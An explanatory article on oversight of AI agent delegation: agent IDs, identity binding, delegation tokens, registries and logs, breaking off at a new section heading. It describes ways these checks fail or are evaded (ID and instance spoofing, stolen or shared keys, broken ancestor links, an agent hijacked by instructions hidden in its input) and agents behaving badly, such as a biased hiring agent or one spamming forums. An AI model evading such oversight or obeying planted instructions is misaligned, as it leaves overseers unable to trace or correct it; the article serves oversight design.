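# Agent identifiers, registries and activity records as means of overseeing AI delegation in aggregate

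## AI agents, delegation and who can see it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in the world, such as making purchases or sending messages, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers the person who types to it, an agent also deals with third parties on that person's behalf, for example by filling in an airline's booking form, paying, and filing the receipt. In the law article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares older systems to copilots and agents to autopilots. His opening example is Operator, which OpenAI released on 23 January 2025 and which orders groceries or books flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

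People and organisations delegate a little each time they give an agent such a task. They do this separately, many times a day, and nobody tracks the total. Since 2024 researchers have proposed tools that might make tracking it possible: identifiers for agents, links from agents to legally accountable people, registries in which others can look an agent up, and activity logs, which store selected inputs and outputs. These tools are meant to provide visibility, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses to mean information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how.

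Surveys give a rough idea of how far delegation had gone by late 2026. In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. The survey drew 1,719 responses in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Its percentages count respondents, so they don't show how many tasks were delegated to agents. Shoppers have moved more slowly. In November 2026, an analyst at the software company Salesforce said in an interview for KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* that about 8 per cent of shoppers had let an agent buy something for them.

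These figures cannot be combined into a total, and neither can those from companies that track shop traffic. Adobe counts visitors who reach a retailer through a link from an AI service but, as etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) points out, publishes no absolute share of traffic. Adobe found that visitors from AI services bought at a rate 72 per cent higher than other visitors on Cyber Monday, while the analytics firm Quantum Metric found that they bought less often than the average visitor during the five days before. Salesforce expected 20 per cent of holiday shopping traffic to be non-human, but that category includes other automated tools as well as agents, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026).

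### Who sees a single purchase

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy walking boots for under £120, to arrive by Friday. She is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from law and economics, where a principal hands a task to someone whose information and incentives differ from her own. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to AI, with humans as the principals and the system as the agent.

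The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and serves it to her. It may not have built the underlying model. Microsoft, for example, put OpenAI's systems into its own products. For her task, the deployer starts an agent instance, a running copy of the agent with its own user, history, memory and tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares instances to the running copies of a program that an operating system numbers and tracks. The paper singles out instances because two copies of the same agent can have different users and behave differently, and so may deserve different treatment.

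The instance opens pages at three shops and starts a sub-agent (an agent that does part of another agent's task) to read reviews. The instance then picks a pair and pays. The shops and the payment company are service providers, which operate the external tools, websites or interfaces that an agent uses. Each party sees a different part of what happened.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
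|---|---|---|
| Principal | Her instruction and whatever the agent reports back | Intermediate steps, unless the deployer displays them |
| Deployer | The instruction, the pages that came back, every request the instance sent | What agents of other deployers do |
| Shop that made the sale | Page requests and one order | The instruction, the visits to rival shops, perhaps that an agent placed the order |
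| The other two shops | A visit without a sale | Where the money went instead |
| Payment company | Amount, payee and time | The search that led to the payment |
| Public and regulators | Nothing | All of the above |

The deployer has access to an agent's inputs in principle, because it runs the system, but Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that it may choose not to collect or store them to respect its users' privacy. Some cloud providers already sold business customers a service without logs, though Google's version kept them for 72 hours. When a user downloads a model and runs the agent on her own hardware, no separate deployer is involved.

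A shop might also be unable to count its agent customers, because an agent that clicks through pages made for people can look like a person.

The proposals repeatedly draw on two existing web technologies, one of which is the access token. If the woman wants the agent to use her account at a shop, she logs in and approves this, and the shop issues a string of characters that the agent sends with each request in place of her password. The token limits what its holder may do, usually expires, and lets the shop tie the agent's requests to her account. But the common kind of token, which follows a standard called OAuth, works service by service. Chan and colleagues observed in 2025 that such a token cannot link what an agent does at one service to what it does at another, or link a sub-agent to the agent that started it.

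The other is the digital signature. A signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature and message belong together. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A deployer could sign a statement that a request comes from a particular instance, and a shop could verify the signature without contacting the deployer. The check shows that the holder of the private key signed the statement, but not who the holder is or whether the statement is true.

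### Harm that appears only in the total

An aggregate view of AI delegation is useful because of what Chan and colleagues called "delayed and diffuse impacts" in their 2024 paper. They call an impact diffuse, roughly, when it is hard to spot in any one case and clearest across many cases. It may be delayed if users give agents goals that take a long time to reach. Hardly anyone needs an aggregate view for a purchase such as a pair of boots.

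Their example is a hiring agent that a company tells to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens résumés, conducts interviews, makes the final decision and later analyses how the new employees perform. If the agent is biased, the company may struggle to detect the bias, and the worst consequences may be apparent only to someone who looks at how companies use such agents in aggregate. Companies do appear to delegate decisions this important. In a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the consultancy EY (2026), 41 per cent said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions.

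A hypothetical example shows why one company would miss the bias. Suppose half of the qualified applicants everywhere belong to a certain group, each company hires 20 people a year through the agent, and the agent picks members of the group 45 per cent of the time instead of 50. A company would then hire nine of them on average, where a fair process would give ten. Chance alone commonly moves that number by two in either direction (the standard deviation is about 2.2), so neither the company nor an auditor who visited it could detect the bias. Across 1,000 such companies, about 9,000 of the 20,000 hires would come from the group, instead of the expected 10,000. That shortfall of 1,000 is about fourteen times the standard deviation of the pooled number, which is about 70.

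The pooling works only if somebody knows which hires went through the agent, what the applicant pools looked like, and how to make the companies' records comparable. The bias must also run in the same direction everywhere. That is plausible where agents share an underlying model, since the same paper warns that agents with common components may have common failure modes. If two widely used agents were biased in opposite directions, the pooled total could show no bias even though each agent treated applicants unfairly, and only a breakdown by agent would reveal the problem.

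Delay makes matters worse. The company gathers performance data only on the people it hired, so the agent's own later analysis may never expose the mistake.

Something like this may already have happened without agents. In a 2023 paper, Chan and colleagues cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States, an effect that a tenant could not have seen from one rent bill.

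Cumulative delegation is the sum of many separate decisions to let AI agents act. Together, these decisions may reduce human oversight even if no single one does. The concern is the delegation itself, whereas a biased hiring agent does harm through its decisions. The 2023 paper describes two ways people may cede power. They may do so in one step, as when a government lets a system decide taxation policy, or gradually, as separate groups each find reason to delegate more central functions. In the gradual case, the collective risk may never be large enough to concern any one party. Other writers discuss the end point as gradual disempowerment.

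The 2024 paper adds a reason the process could be hard to reverse. As agents take over dealings with the legal or financial system, the human alternative, such as hiring a lawyer, may become slower and more expensive by comparison. Each person who delegates under those conditions chooses sensibly. Neither paper treats the outcome as settled, and the earlier one stresses that ceding power would be the result of collective human decisions. But people can hardly make such a decision collectively if they do not know how much they have already delegated.

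### From visibility to infrastructure

The 2023 paper mostly proposed general remedies: audits, better documentation, tracking of computing power, and perhaps a ban on highly agentic systems in sectors such as energy or criminal justice. *Visibility into AI Agents*, published in January 2024, turned to agents already in use. It argued that tests before release cannot account for the tools users connect or the changes they make to a system afterwards. It assessed three measures: agent identifiers, which indicate whether an agent, and possibly which agent, is involved in an interaction; real-time monitoring, which flags problematic behaviour as it happens; and activity logs, which keep a record for later study. Agents still struggled with some simple tasks at the time, and the paper called for more research before adoption, above all on privacy and the concentration of power.

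Agents were on sale by January 2025, the month Operator was released. That month, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* placed identifiers within a much larger scheme of technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it deals with others. The paper compares these to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer in a different way from training drivers. The scheme includes identity binding, which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, and an agent ID, which is a unique identifier for an instance of an agent together with the information attached to it. It also covers ways to report incidents and to undo an agent's actions. Kolt reached a similar position from a legal perspective, making visibility one of three principles for governing agents, along with inclusivity and liability.

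The 2024 paper held that societies need, at minimum, to know how much they rely on agents and whether that reliance is justified. The 2025 paper describes the tools in more detail but gives less attention to aggregate oversight, meaning a society's ability to observe and influence the total extent and pattern of delegation. It leaves more diffuse impacts, such as widespread unemployment, out of its scope, and most of the uses it lists for agent IDs and identity binding concern trust between parties, or tracing and stopping a particular agent that does harm. One notable exception is Chan and colleagues' suggestion that separate channels for agent traffic would yield transaction data for studying the economic effects of agents in large numbers. Tools for tracing single agents might also serve aggregate oversight, but showing this would require a separate argument.

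### The argument in five premises

The argument starts with a single action and ends with the response of a whole society. Each premise comes with what it would require in the example of the boots or the hiring agent.

1. **Observers can tie actions to agent instances.** The shop can tell that a particular instance ordered the boots, and that the order did not come from a person or an ordinary program.
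2. **Observers can tie instances to accountable people.** Someone with proper authority can find out which customer or company stands behind the instance.
3. **Record holders can combine records across providers.** The deployer, the shop and the payment company each hold a trace of the same purchase, and a statistician can count it once.
4. **The totals reveal delegation.** A rising count means that people have handed over more decisions, and not merely that agents now send more requests per task.
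5. **Those who see the totals can act on them.** A regulator, a legislature or the companies themselves can change how employers use hiring agents once the bias is visible.

The conclusion needs all five to hold, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all held would be about one in three. In practice each may hold only partly, and much depends on coverage, the share of all agent activity that an identifier, registry or record captures.

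The premises also have different roles. Without premise 2, one could still count agent purchases but could not distinguish a thousand shoppers from one company running a thousand instances, which is a very different pattern of delegation. Better engineering can strengthen premises 1 to 3, but it helps much less with premise 4, which depends on what the numbers mean, and least with premise 5. On premise 5, Chan and colleagues conceded in 2024 that even with a comprehensive understanding of what agents do, the people whom agents harm may lack the power to intervene.

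## Identifiers for individual agents

Premise 1 requires the order for the boots to carry something that distinguishes the agent instance that placed it from people, ordinary programs and every other instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID designed for this purpose, and later proposals draw on it. The ID contains an identifier and attributes, which can be any other information about the instance.

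### What an ID contains

The identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first part, and the second part is unique to each instance. A system here means a model together with the software that runs it, so the system identifier changes if ChatGPT moves to a different model. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies one aircraft, and an inspector can use it to find that aircraft's history and information about others of the same type.

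Attributes may describe how an instance has behaved, how its system performed in tests, what instructions it runs under, or which other instances it is related to. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that deployers start with a system card (a published description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances. An instance's ancestors are those that created it or passed their context to it, and its descendants are those it created or passed its context to.

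*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a longer list of what a useful identity record contains: the instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope and validity period of its authority, and evidence for later reconstructing what it did. The 2024 list mainly helps a shop decide whether to deal with an agent, while the 2026 list would be more useful to an investigator. Measuring delegation requires little from either list beyond the identifier and the links between instances. Without those links, a single task that an agent splits among ten sub-agents looks like ten tasks.

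### Three ways to attack an ID

Chan and colleagues name four conditions that must hold before the shop can trust an ID it receives. The ID must be identical to the one the deployer created, the deployer must be its author, the ID must belong to the instance placing the order, and the shop must trust the deployer. An attacker can try to make any of the first three fail.

Tampering means that an attacker alters the ID on its way to the shop, perhaps by deleting a past incident from it. TLS, the protocol behind "https" web addresses, already protects most online traffic against this.

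In ID spoofing, the attacker writes a new ID and claims that a reputable deployer wrote it. The deployer can counter this by signing its IDs, with a trusted third party confirming which public key belongs to the deployer. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) builds part of the check into the identifier. The agent's software feeds its public key, the provider's domain name and a timestamp into a hash function, which produces a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse, and uses that string as the identifier. The agent then signs the identifier together with a list of its skills, which proves that it holds the matching private key. An attacker who copies the identifier doesn't have that key, so they can't produce the signature. Anyone can repeat the hash and check the signature.

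In instance spoofing, the attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. A signature on the ID does not prevent this, because the deployer did issue the ID. The defence is to bind the ID to each output of the instance, and Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed claims about origin to images and other content. For requests to a shop, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an equivalent called a proof-of-possession token. The agent's software signs each request separately, and the signature covers the address, the time and a number used only once. A thief who copies the token but lacks the private key cannot sign a new request. In *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), the organisation that vouches for the agent can also name a single recipient in the token, so that a shop that receives it cannot present it elsewhere.

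*IDs for AI Systems* sets aside whether the deployer can be trusted and whether the attributes are accurate. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the GPT-4 system card, so an ID that linked to the card could have passed every check and still misled its reader. An outdated card would hardly affect a count of agents, but a deployer that gave many instances the same ID would distort the count badly, and its signature would be valid each time.

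### Where the identifier appears

A deployer also has to decide when to show the identifier and to whom. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) breaks this into three choices.

One question is which outputs carry the identifier. A request to a shop's software can include it in a simple header. An image could carry it as a watermark, though a hostile user may be able to remove that. Deployers might reserve identifiers for significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for more than a certain amount of computing power. If only purchases carried them, there would be a trace of the boots order but not of the visits to the two shops that didn't get the sale.

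Another choice is who can see the identifier. When an agent makes a payment, the identifier could be visible to the bank, the other party, the provider of the bank's software interface, or some combination of them. Other agents may also need to see it for anyone to notice problems that arise between agents.

The last is how specific the identifier is. It can point to one agent or show only that some agent took part. The vaguer kind would be enough for a first estimate of how many orders come from agents. The same paper suggests that summary statistics based on identifiers could inform governments and the public about how much agents operate in high-risk settings. But with the vaguer kind, forty orders from one instance would look the same as one order from each of forty instances.

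All of this suits agents that send structured requests, but an agent that clicks through a shop's ordinary pages has no obvious place to put an ID. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues considered it probably infeasible to link mouse clicks to agents and wondered whether linking groups of actions would be better. A shop also cannot infer from a missing ID that its customer is a person because, as they noted, traditional programs have no IDs and extending the scheme to all software could be infeasible.

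### What counts as one agent

Giving each instance an identifier requires a rule for telling instances apart. In *IDs for AI Systems*, an instance corresponds to an initial user and a context window (the text available to the model). A chat session is the simple case, and Chan and colleagues also work through several harder ones, which the table summarises.

| Case | What happens | Suggested rule |
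|---|---|---|
| Reloaded session | A user reopens a saved conversation | Keep the original ID, or issue a new one that links to it |
| Regenerated answer | A user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both | Give each branch its own ID, linked to the ancestor |
| Composite | Software combines several instances into a new one | Give the composite a new ID, linked to those of its parts |
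| Fine-tuned copy | A user trains the system further on her own data | Give the copy a new system identifier, linked to the original's |

These rules are based on cause and effect. A reloaded session keeps its ID because its earlier mistakes still affect how it will behave. Two branches share a past, but after they split, neither affects the other unless they interact or act on the same thing, such as a shared bank account, so each needs its own ID. The parts of a composite can keep running alongside it.

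Under these rules, shopping for one pair of boots could easily produce four IDs: the original instance, two branches after the woman regenerates an answer, and the sub-agent that reads reviews. A statistician who followed the links back to the original instance would count one delegation instead of four, which is closer to what the woman delegated.

The deployer can apply the rules only to events it sees. If a user runs a program on her own computer that consults one instance at each of two deployers and merges their answers, neither deployer can detect the combined system, although that system may be what acts.

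Experts disagree about what makes an agent the same agent over time. The 2024 design treats a change of model as a change of system. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats the model, the software that drives it and the machine it runs on as replaceable, and identifies the continuing agent by its identity record, private memory and versioned code. If the deployer of the woman's shopping agent changes its model but the agent still remembers her shoe size, it gets a new system identifier under the first approach and remains the same agent under the second. Someone tracing a fault in a model would want the change on record, while someone studying how long people rely on a particular agent would want continuity. A record can hold both the system identifier and the continuing agent's identity, provided that the people who compile statistics state which one they count. *How to Count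 AIs* (2026) raises the legal question of whether a swarm of seventeen instances is one agent or seventeen.

### Agents that last for seconds

Sub-agents are harder to identify because an agent may start one, use it for a moment and discard it. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala et al., 2025) gives every run of a short-lived agent a unique ID, even if the run lasts "mere seconds". A copy of an agent receives its own ID and a record of its origin. A sub-agent receives an ID and a signed credential that names its parent and the time of its creation.

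In one example, a temporary agent has to transform some data. It queries a directory to find a suitable tool, and the software that started the agent issues a credential valid for 15 minutes. The credential names one copy of the tool, one permitted action and one job. The tool checks all of this before it starts work. A stolen credential would therefore be of little use to a thief and would soon expire.

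*InterSAGE* (2026) takes a similar approach. Parent agents create child identities with limited powers, and tokens expire when the agent ends. In *L3M* (2026), a child's name starts with its parent's, so a parent can find all its descendants by searching for names that start with its own. This makes descendants easy to count, but it depends on a common naming system, which agents at different deployers may not have.

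A credential must leave a record after it expires because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, agents that exist only briefly can have durable effects. If the woman complains about her boots a month after buying them, somebody must be able to look up the ID of the sub-agent that read the reviews, even though it is no longer running.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a standards proposal, instead starts from existing standards for workloads, which are running pieces of software such as a process or a service, and proposes applying them to agents. Its authors include staff of Amazon's cloud division and several security companies. By September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, had adopted the draft and replaced it with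 its own. An earlier text of the proposal, on the editors' website for the IETF (2026) draft, requires every agent to have a unique identifier that stays stable for the lifetime of the workload identity. According to the minutes of an IETF (2026) meeting in June, authentication should rely on a credential that proves ownership of the identifier, since anyone can copy the identifier itself.

A workload may not correspond to an agent instance with one user and one history. *ExecWeave* (2026) explains that a sub-agent may share a process with its parent, and that two agents may issue commands through the same program. A record therefore has to identify both the agent and the process, rather than infer one from the other. If the workload approach prevails, services may be able to recognise which software contacted them but not how many tasks people gave it.

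Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6 per cent ran agents on shared API keys, which are secret strings that a program presents to gain access to a service. Agents that share a key look like one customer to the service.

### Scam calls across several deployers

Links between instances matter most when an agent spreads its work across companies. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, potentially at different deployers, and each calls victims through a telephone company. Every sub-agent gives the telephone company an ID that names its deployer and links to the original agent, and the telephone company stores the ID with its record of the call.

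Some victims complain to the telephone company, which notifies the police. Officers look up the calls, contact the deployers named in the IDs and, if necessary, obtain a warrant for the deployers' logs. They follow the links upwards to find the original agent and the user behind it.

Chan and colleagues conclude that, on a conservative view, IDs might save the investigators time but not make anything newly possible. If the telephone company recorded the sub-agents' IP addresses, the police could already ask internet providers to trace them. For a single investigation, that conclusion seems right. The time saved matters more in aggregate oversight, because police can use warrants to trace one gang, but nobody could trace a million ordinary calls that way. A link that arrives with each call lets software group the calls automatically.

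The scheme is weak when an agent at one deployer starts a sub-agent at another. The second deployer sees only a new customer, so the scammer's agent could leave out the link or name an innocent agent as the parent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the parent co-sign each link when independent deployers delegate to each other on demand and keep no public log. The scammer could not easily frame an innocent agent, because that agent would not have signed, but co-signing does not force anyone to declare a parent.

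*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents that an agent creates for part of a task from copies that persist and do their own work. It adds that an agent may also delegate to another that already exists. A rule that deployers must link each new instance to its creator would miss this kind of delegation. The paper also notes that an agent can currently create others with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which the new agents act. Delegation tokens, which record what a user has authorised, are meant to fill part of that gap.

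*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which agent A gives a task to agent B, and B calls an outside service. The log records B's call but not that A began the task. The paper proposes a measure called attribution completeness, the fraction of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. A low figure would be a reason not to treat each recorded agent as a separate decision to delegate.

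A careful scammer would choose deployers that issue no IDs, or run the agents on private hardware. Chan and colleagues reply that the telephone company could demand an ID before it connects anyone. The company would then have to work out which callers are agents.

### Tokens, IP addresses and watermarks

Internet companies already have ways to recognise their customers, but an ID would also let them report the same agent under one name. Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts spamming several online forums. One forum can revoke its API token and block its IP address, but the agent can continue on the others, and the forums have no shared way to identify it in a report. If the agent had presented an ID, its deployer would receive several complaints about the same instance and could shut it down. Chan and colleagues admit that users might notice the problem themselves, but think IDs would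 be a useful backup where people run many agents with little supervision.

Each token works with only one service, as the boots example showed. Chan and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that tokens do not apply when two agents deal directly with each other. An IP address appears across services, but it may change over time, and several users may share it. It identifies a connection, which may serve many instances at once.

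Watermarks show that text, images or audio came from an AI system, but by themselves contain no information about the particular instance. They also cannot mark an action such as a purchase, which has no text or picture to carry the watermark. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues describe identifiers as a generalisation of watermarks, since identifiers can cover everything an agent outputs, including its use of outside tools. The two can work together, because a watermark in a picture can carry an ID.

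An ID has an advantage over all three because it stays with the instance from one service to the next. This persistence makes counting possible, but it also allows users to be tracked, much as cookies allow tracking of people who browse the web.

### Stolen, lent and missing IDs

These techniques give premise 1 reasonable support for agents that send structured requests, but that support weakens if the deployer, the user or the shop does not cooperate.

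An attacker who steals an ID and its private key can send spam or carry out a cyberattack under someone else's name. Chan and colleagues worry that people who rely too much on IDs could then accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to defend themselves. They recommend that investigators not treat an ID as conclusive evidence, and that anyone who can see an ID be able to find out if it has been compromised. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) tries to prevent the theft by keeping the agent's keys in hardware, as passkeys do for people who log in without a password. The agent then can't hand the keys over, even if an attacker fools it.

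Hardware is less effective against an operator who wants to share a credential. Otsuka and colleagues warn that someone could run hundreds of instances at once under the same identity. Tying the credential to a protected area of a processor makes this harder, but the operator can reproduce the arrangement on further machines, and a shop would count the hundreds of instances as one. Otsuka and colleagues also describe a hijacked agent whose credentials remain valid while it follows instructions an attacker has hidden in its input. The log then records the right instance, but the agent's principal never chose to delegate the action.

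Users may also lend their IDs. Chan and colleagues expect some users to be discouraged from doing so because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. They offer no comparable solution for someone who uses a legitimate agent to buy goods and then passes them on, which they compare to an adult buying alcohol for a minor.

Ancestor links are even easier to break. A user can copy the text of an old session into a new one. The new session then behaves much like a continuation of the old one but has a new ID and no recorded ancestors. The deployer could look for such copies by comparing what the same user enters in different sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high. This check would also fail if the user pasted the text into another deployer's service, unless the two companies compared their customers' conversations.

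## Linking an agent's actions to an accountable person

A shop can learn from an agent ID which instance ordered the walking boots, but not necessarily whose instance it was. Under Premise 2, someone with proper authority must be able to find this out. The main tool is identity binding, in which someone verifies a legal identity and then links it to the agent.

Recording which agent or account took an action is one step, and identifying the person behind it is another. Either can succeed without the other. Banks have to verify who their customers are, but if a customer's agent makes a payment using her password, the bank has no record that an agent made it. A forum may link every post to an account without knowing who opened the account.

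The accountable person's identity does not have to be public. Anyone can read a car's licence plate, but finding the owner takes a registry. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities behind agents and reveal one when, for example, a victim needs it for legal action. The intermediary could also confirm that a real person is responsible for the agent without naming them.

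A statistician counting delegation needs only a pseudonym for each principal, not a name. But one principal must not be able to obtain many pseudonyms. Chan and colleagues mention a case in which, according to US prosecutors, one person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music synthetically and streaming it through fake accounts. Counting accounts would have overstated the number of listeners.

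An agent may have several accountable parties: the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them both. A researcher who studies how individuals delegate would want the employee's identity, while someone seeking compensation would probably prefer the company's.

### Logging in, registering and delegating

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to link an agent's identity to a person's by extending the login technologies OAuth and OpenID Connect. OpenID Connect lets an identity provider confirm to other websites who a user is, as Google does when someone clicks "Log in with Google". The extended version would let a service check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is trying to do.

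It works in four steps:

1. The user logs in with the identity provider.
2. The user registers the agent with the same provider, so that others can later ask the provider about it. The company that supplies the agent could do this automatically.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which authorises this agent to do particular things.
4. The agent presents its tokens to a service. The service checks the signature and expiry date, confirms with the provider that the tokens for the user and the agent are valid, and compares the request with the agent's permissions.

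Registration creates an entry in the provider's own records, which need not be a publicly searchable registry. The scheme uses three tokens.

| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the user, with the identity provider's signature, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | Information about the agent, which may include a unique identifier, documentation, capabilities, limitations and relationships to other AI systems |
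| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the agent's permissions, conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it, and the user's signature; optionally, a summary of the agent's goal and an address for logs |

The references can be hashes of the other two tokens. If a thief attached a delegation token to a different agent, the hash would not match that agent's ID token, and the service would refuse the request.

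South and colleagues want users to sign the delegation token themselves, so that they knowingly grant the permissions. But most people do not keep a signing key, so a company might keep one for them and use it when they click "allow". The signature would then prove what the company's software did, and only indirectly what the user wanted.

The scheme also accepts identities that vary widely in strength. A token may lead to an email account, a more robust digital identity or an employee's work account. An email account might be enough for a shop that takes payment in advance, but it would be little use to a court if its owner had given a false name.

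Permissions are also hard to specify because people describe tasks loosely. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too imprecise to enforce on its own. They propose that a language model translate the user's instructions into exact rules about resources, such as which folders the agent may open, and that the user review the rules before they take effect. They admit that users may overlook translation errors, especially when the rules are long.

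### Verifiable credentials

The same paper considers an alternative, verifiable credentials, which follow a World Wide Web Consortium standard. An issuer, such as an employer, signs a set of claims about a user or an agent. The holder stores this credential and shows it directly to a service, which can check the signature without contacting the issuer. The issuer therefore doesn't have to learn where the holder uses the credential.

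The holder can also disclose only some of the claims. An agent could prove to a supplier that it is allowed to spend $500 on a company's behalf without revealing which employee sent it. Under OpenID Connect, the identity provider takes part in every login and could build a profile of what a user's agents do across many services. South and colleagues suggest showing each service a different pseudonym for the same user. That would make it harder for the services to compare records, but the provider would still know who the user was.

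OpenID Connect already has widely used software for renewing tokens, cancelling them and restricting them to one recipient, whereas developers would have to rebuild these functions at scale for verifiable credentials. But OpenID Connect may require the user to log in separately for every service her agent uses, as people do when they set up a new email program. South and colleagues expect mixtures of the two to be most practical, such as an agent-ID token with a verifiable credential inside it.

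The choice between identity providers and verifiable credentials affects who could compile totals for aggregate oversight. A large identity provider could count how many users have authorised agents, and for which services, because it handles the logins. With verifiable credentials, perhaps no company would have those numbers, which is better for privacy but means a statistician would have to collect them from the services one by one.

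### A $500 agent and its $100 sub-agent

Suppose an employee asks a purchasing agent to restock the office and signs a delegation token that lets the agent spend up to $500 by Friday. The agent starts a sub-agent to buy printer toner and passes on authority to spend $100. The sub-agent orders a cartridge for $80.

If everyone uses compatible tokens, the shop can follow the signatures from the sub-agent to the agent and from the agent to the employee. It can also check that the $80 price is within the sub-agent's limit, and that this limit is within the agent's. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, requires services to check the whole chain and forbids agents from passing on more authority than they have. It also recommends time limits and allows services to cap the length of a chain.

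| Party | What it can verify | What it cannot verify from the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The employee logged in and authorised up to $500 | Whether the agent started a sub-agent, unless someone reports it |
| Deployer of the purchasing agent | The agent had $500 to spend and passed on $100 | What the sub-agent did, if another company runs it |
| Shop | The signatures, the expiry dates and both spending limits | Whether the employee wanted this cartridge, or how much of the $500 remains |

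Some tokens make it mathematically impossible to widen a limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, includes a system that uses one such type, called a Macaroon. To make a token for a sub-agent, the agent's software adds a restriction, such as "at most $100", and computes a new signature from it and the old signature. The sub-agent receives only the new signature and cannot work backwards to the old one, so it cannot remove the restriction. But the method doesn't guarantee that $100 was a sensible limit, and the survey points out that an AI model may select the permissions.

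Checking each token separately also does not keep total spending within the limit. If the agent starts six sub-agents and gives each a token for $100, they can spend $600 in total, although no token exceeds the $500 limit. Someone has to keep a running balance across all the sub-agents. The survey describes a similar system called Bounded Agents, which tracks an agent's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. A company card with a $500 limit would also work if all the sub-agents paid with it.

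The chain can break before any of these checks take place, most simply when the agent logs in as the employee. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, and recommends tokens with separate fields for the user and the agent. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the agent's software gets such a token by sending its own credential and the user's token to the identity provider, which returns a new token identifying both. The shop's log would then show that the employee's agent placed the order.

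The agent might also hand its own $500 token to the sub-agent instead of making a narrower one. If the shop doesn't check who holds the token, it will see a valid order from the purchasing agent and no sign of the sub-agent.

Sometimes an agent's actions cannot be traced to an accountable person. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, has relied on a procedure that lets any program register with a service and receive credentials. The OpenID Foundation's paper warns that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients, with no link to a developer, an organisation or anyone else who could be held accountable for them.

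### Chains across organisations

Most of these problems have known solutions within one company, which runs the identity provider, sets the permissions and controls the tools. South judges that existing standards work well for an assistant with a task such as looking up a customer in the company's own database. They work less well when an agent deals with outsiders or continues for hours after the user has left. A shop may have no reason to trust the employer's identity provider, and it may not understand the permissions because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, services have no shared vocabulary for comparing them. For example, companies may differ on whether "office supplies" includes a laptop.

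Linking an action to a person becomes harder with each agent added to the chain. Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that current standards handle delegation from a user to one agent well, but they found no deployed protocol that could prove which human had authorised an action at the third or fourth step of a chain. They also cite a survey in which only 24.4 per cent of organisations reported full visibility into communications between agents. The November 2026 survey on access control lists several designs that carry limits from one agent to the next, but these will not help a shop until the companies along the chain use them.

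When an agent serves a group, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for an action even without a chain of delegation. An agent in a team's chat channel may take instructions from a dozen people, each with different permissions. The OpenID Foundation's paper found no popular protocol for this case. The employer could accept responsibility for the agent, but its records might not show whose request led to a purchase.

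South and colleagues suggest one way for agents at different organisations to agree on permissions. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes in plain language what its user has permitted. The accounting agent replies with an exact interpretation, such as read-only access to the amount and vendor columns of one set of transactions. Either the user or the project-management agent approves this, and the system logs it. If the agent approves, the log may be complete even though no person has read any of it.

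Premise 2 is therefore fairly secure for a single agent inside a company but weak for long chains that cross company boundaries. Those chains are also where anyone counting delegations would most need to know whether several agents worked for the same principal.

### Whose agent it was, who is liable and who decided

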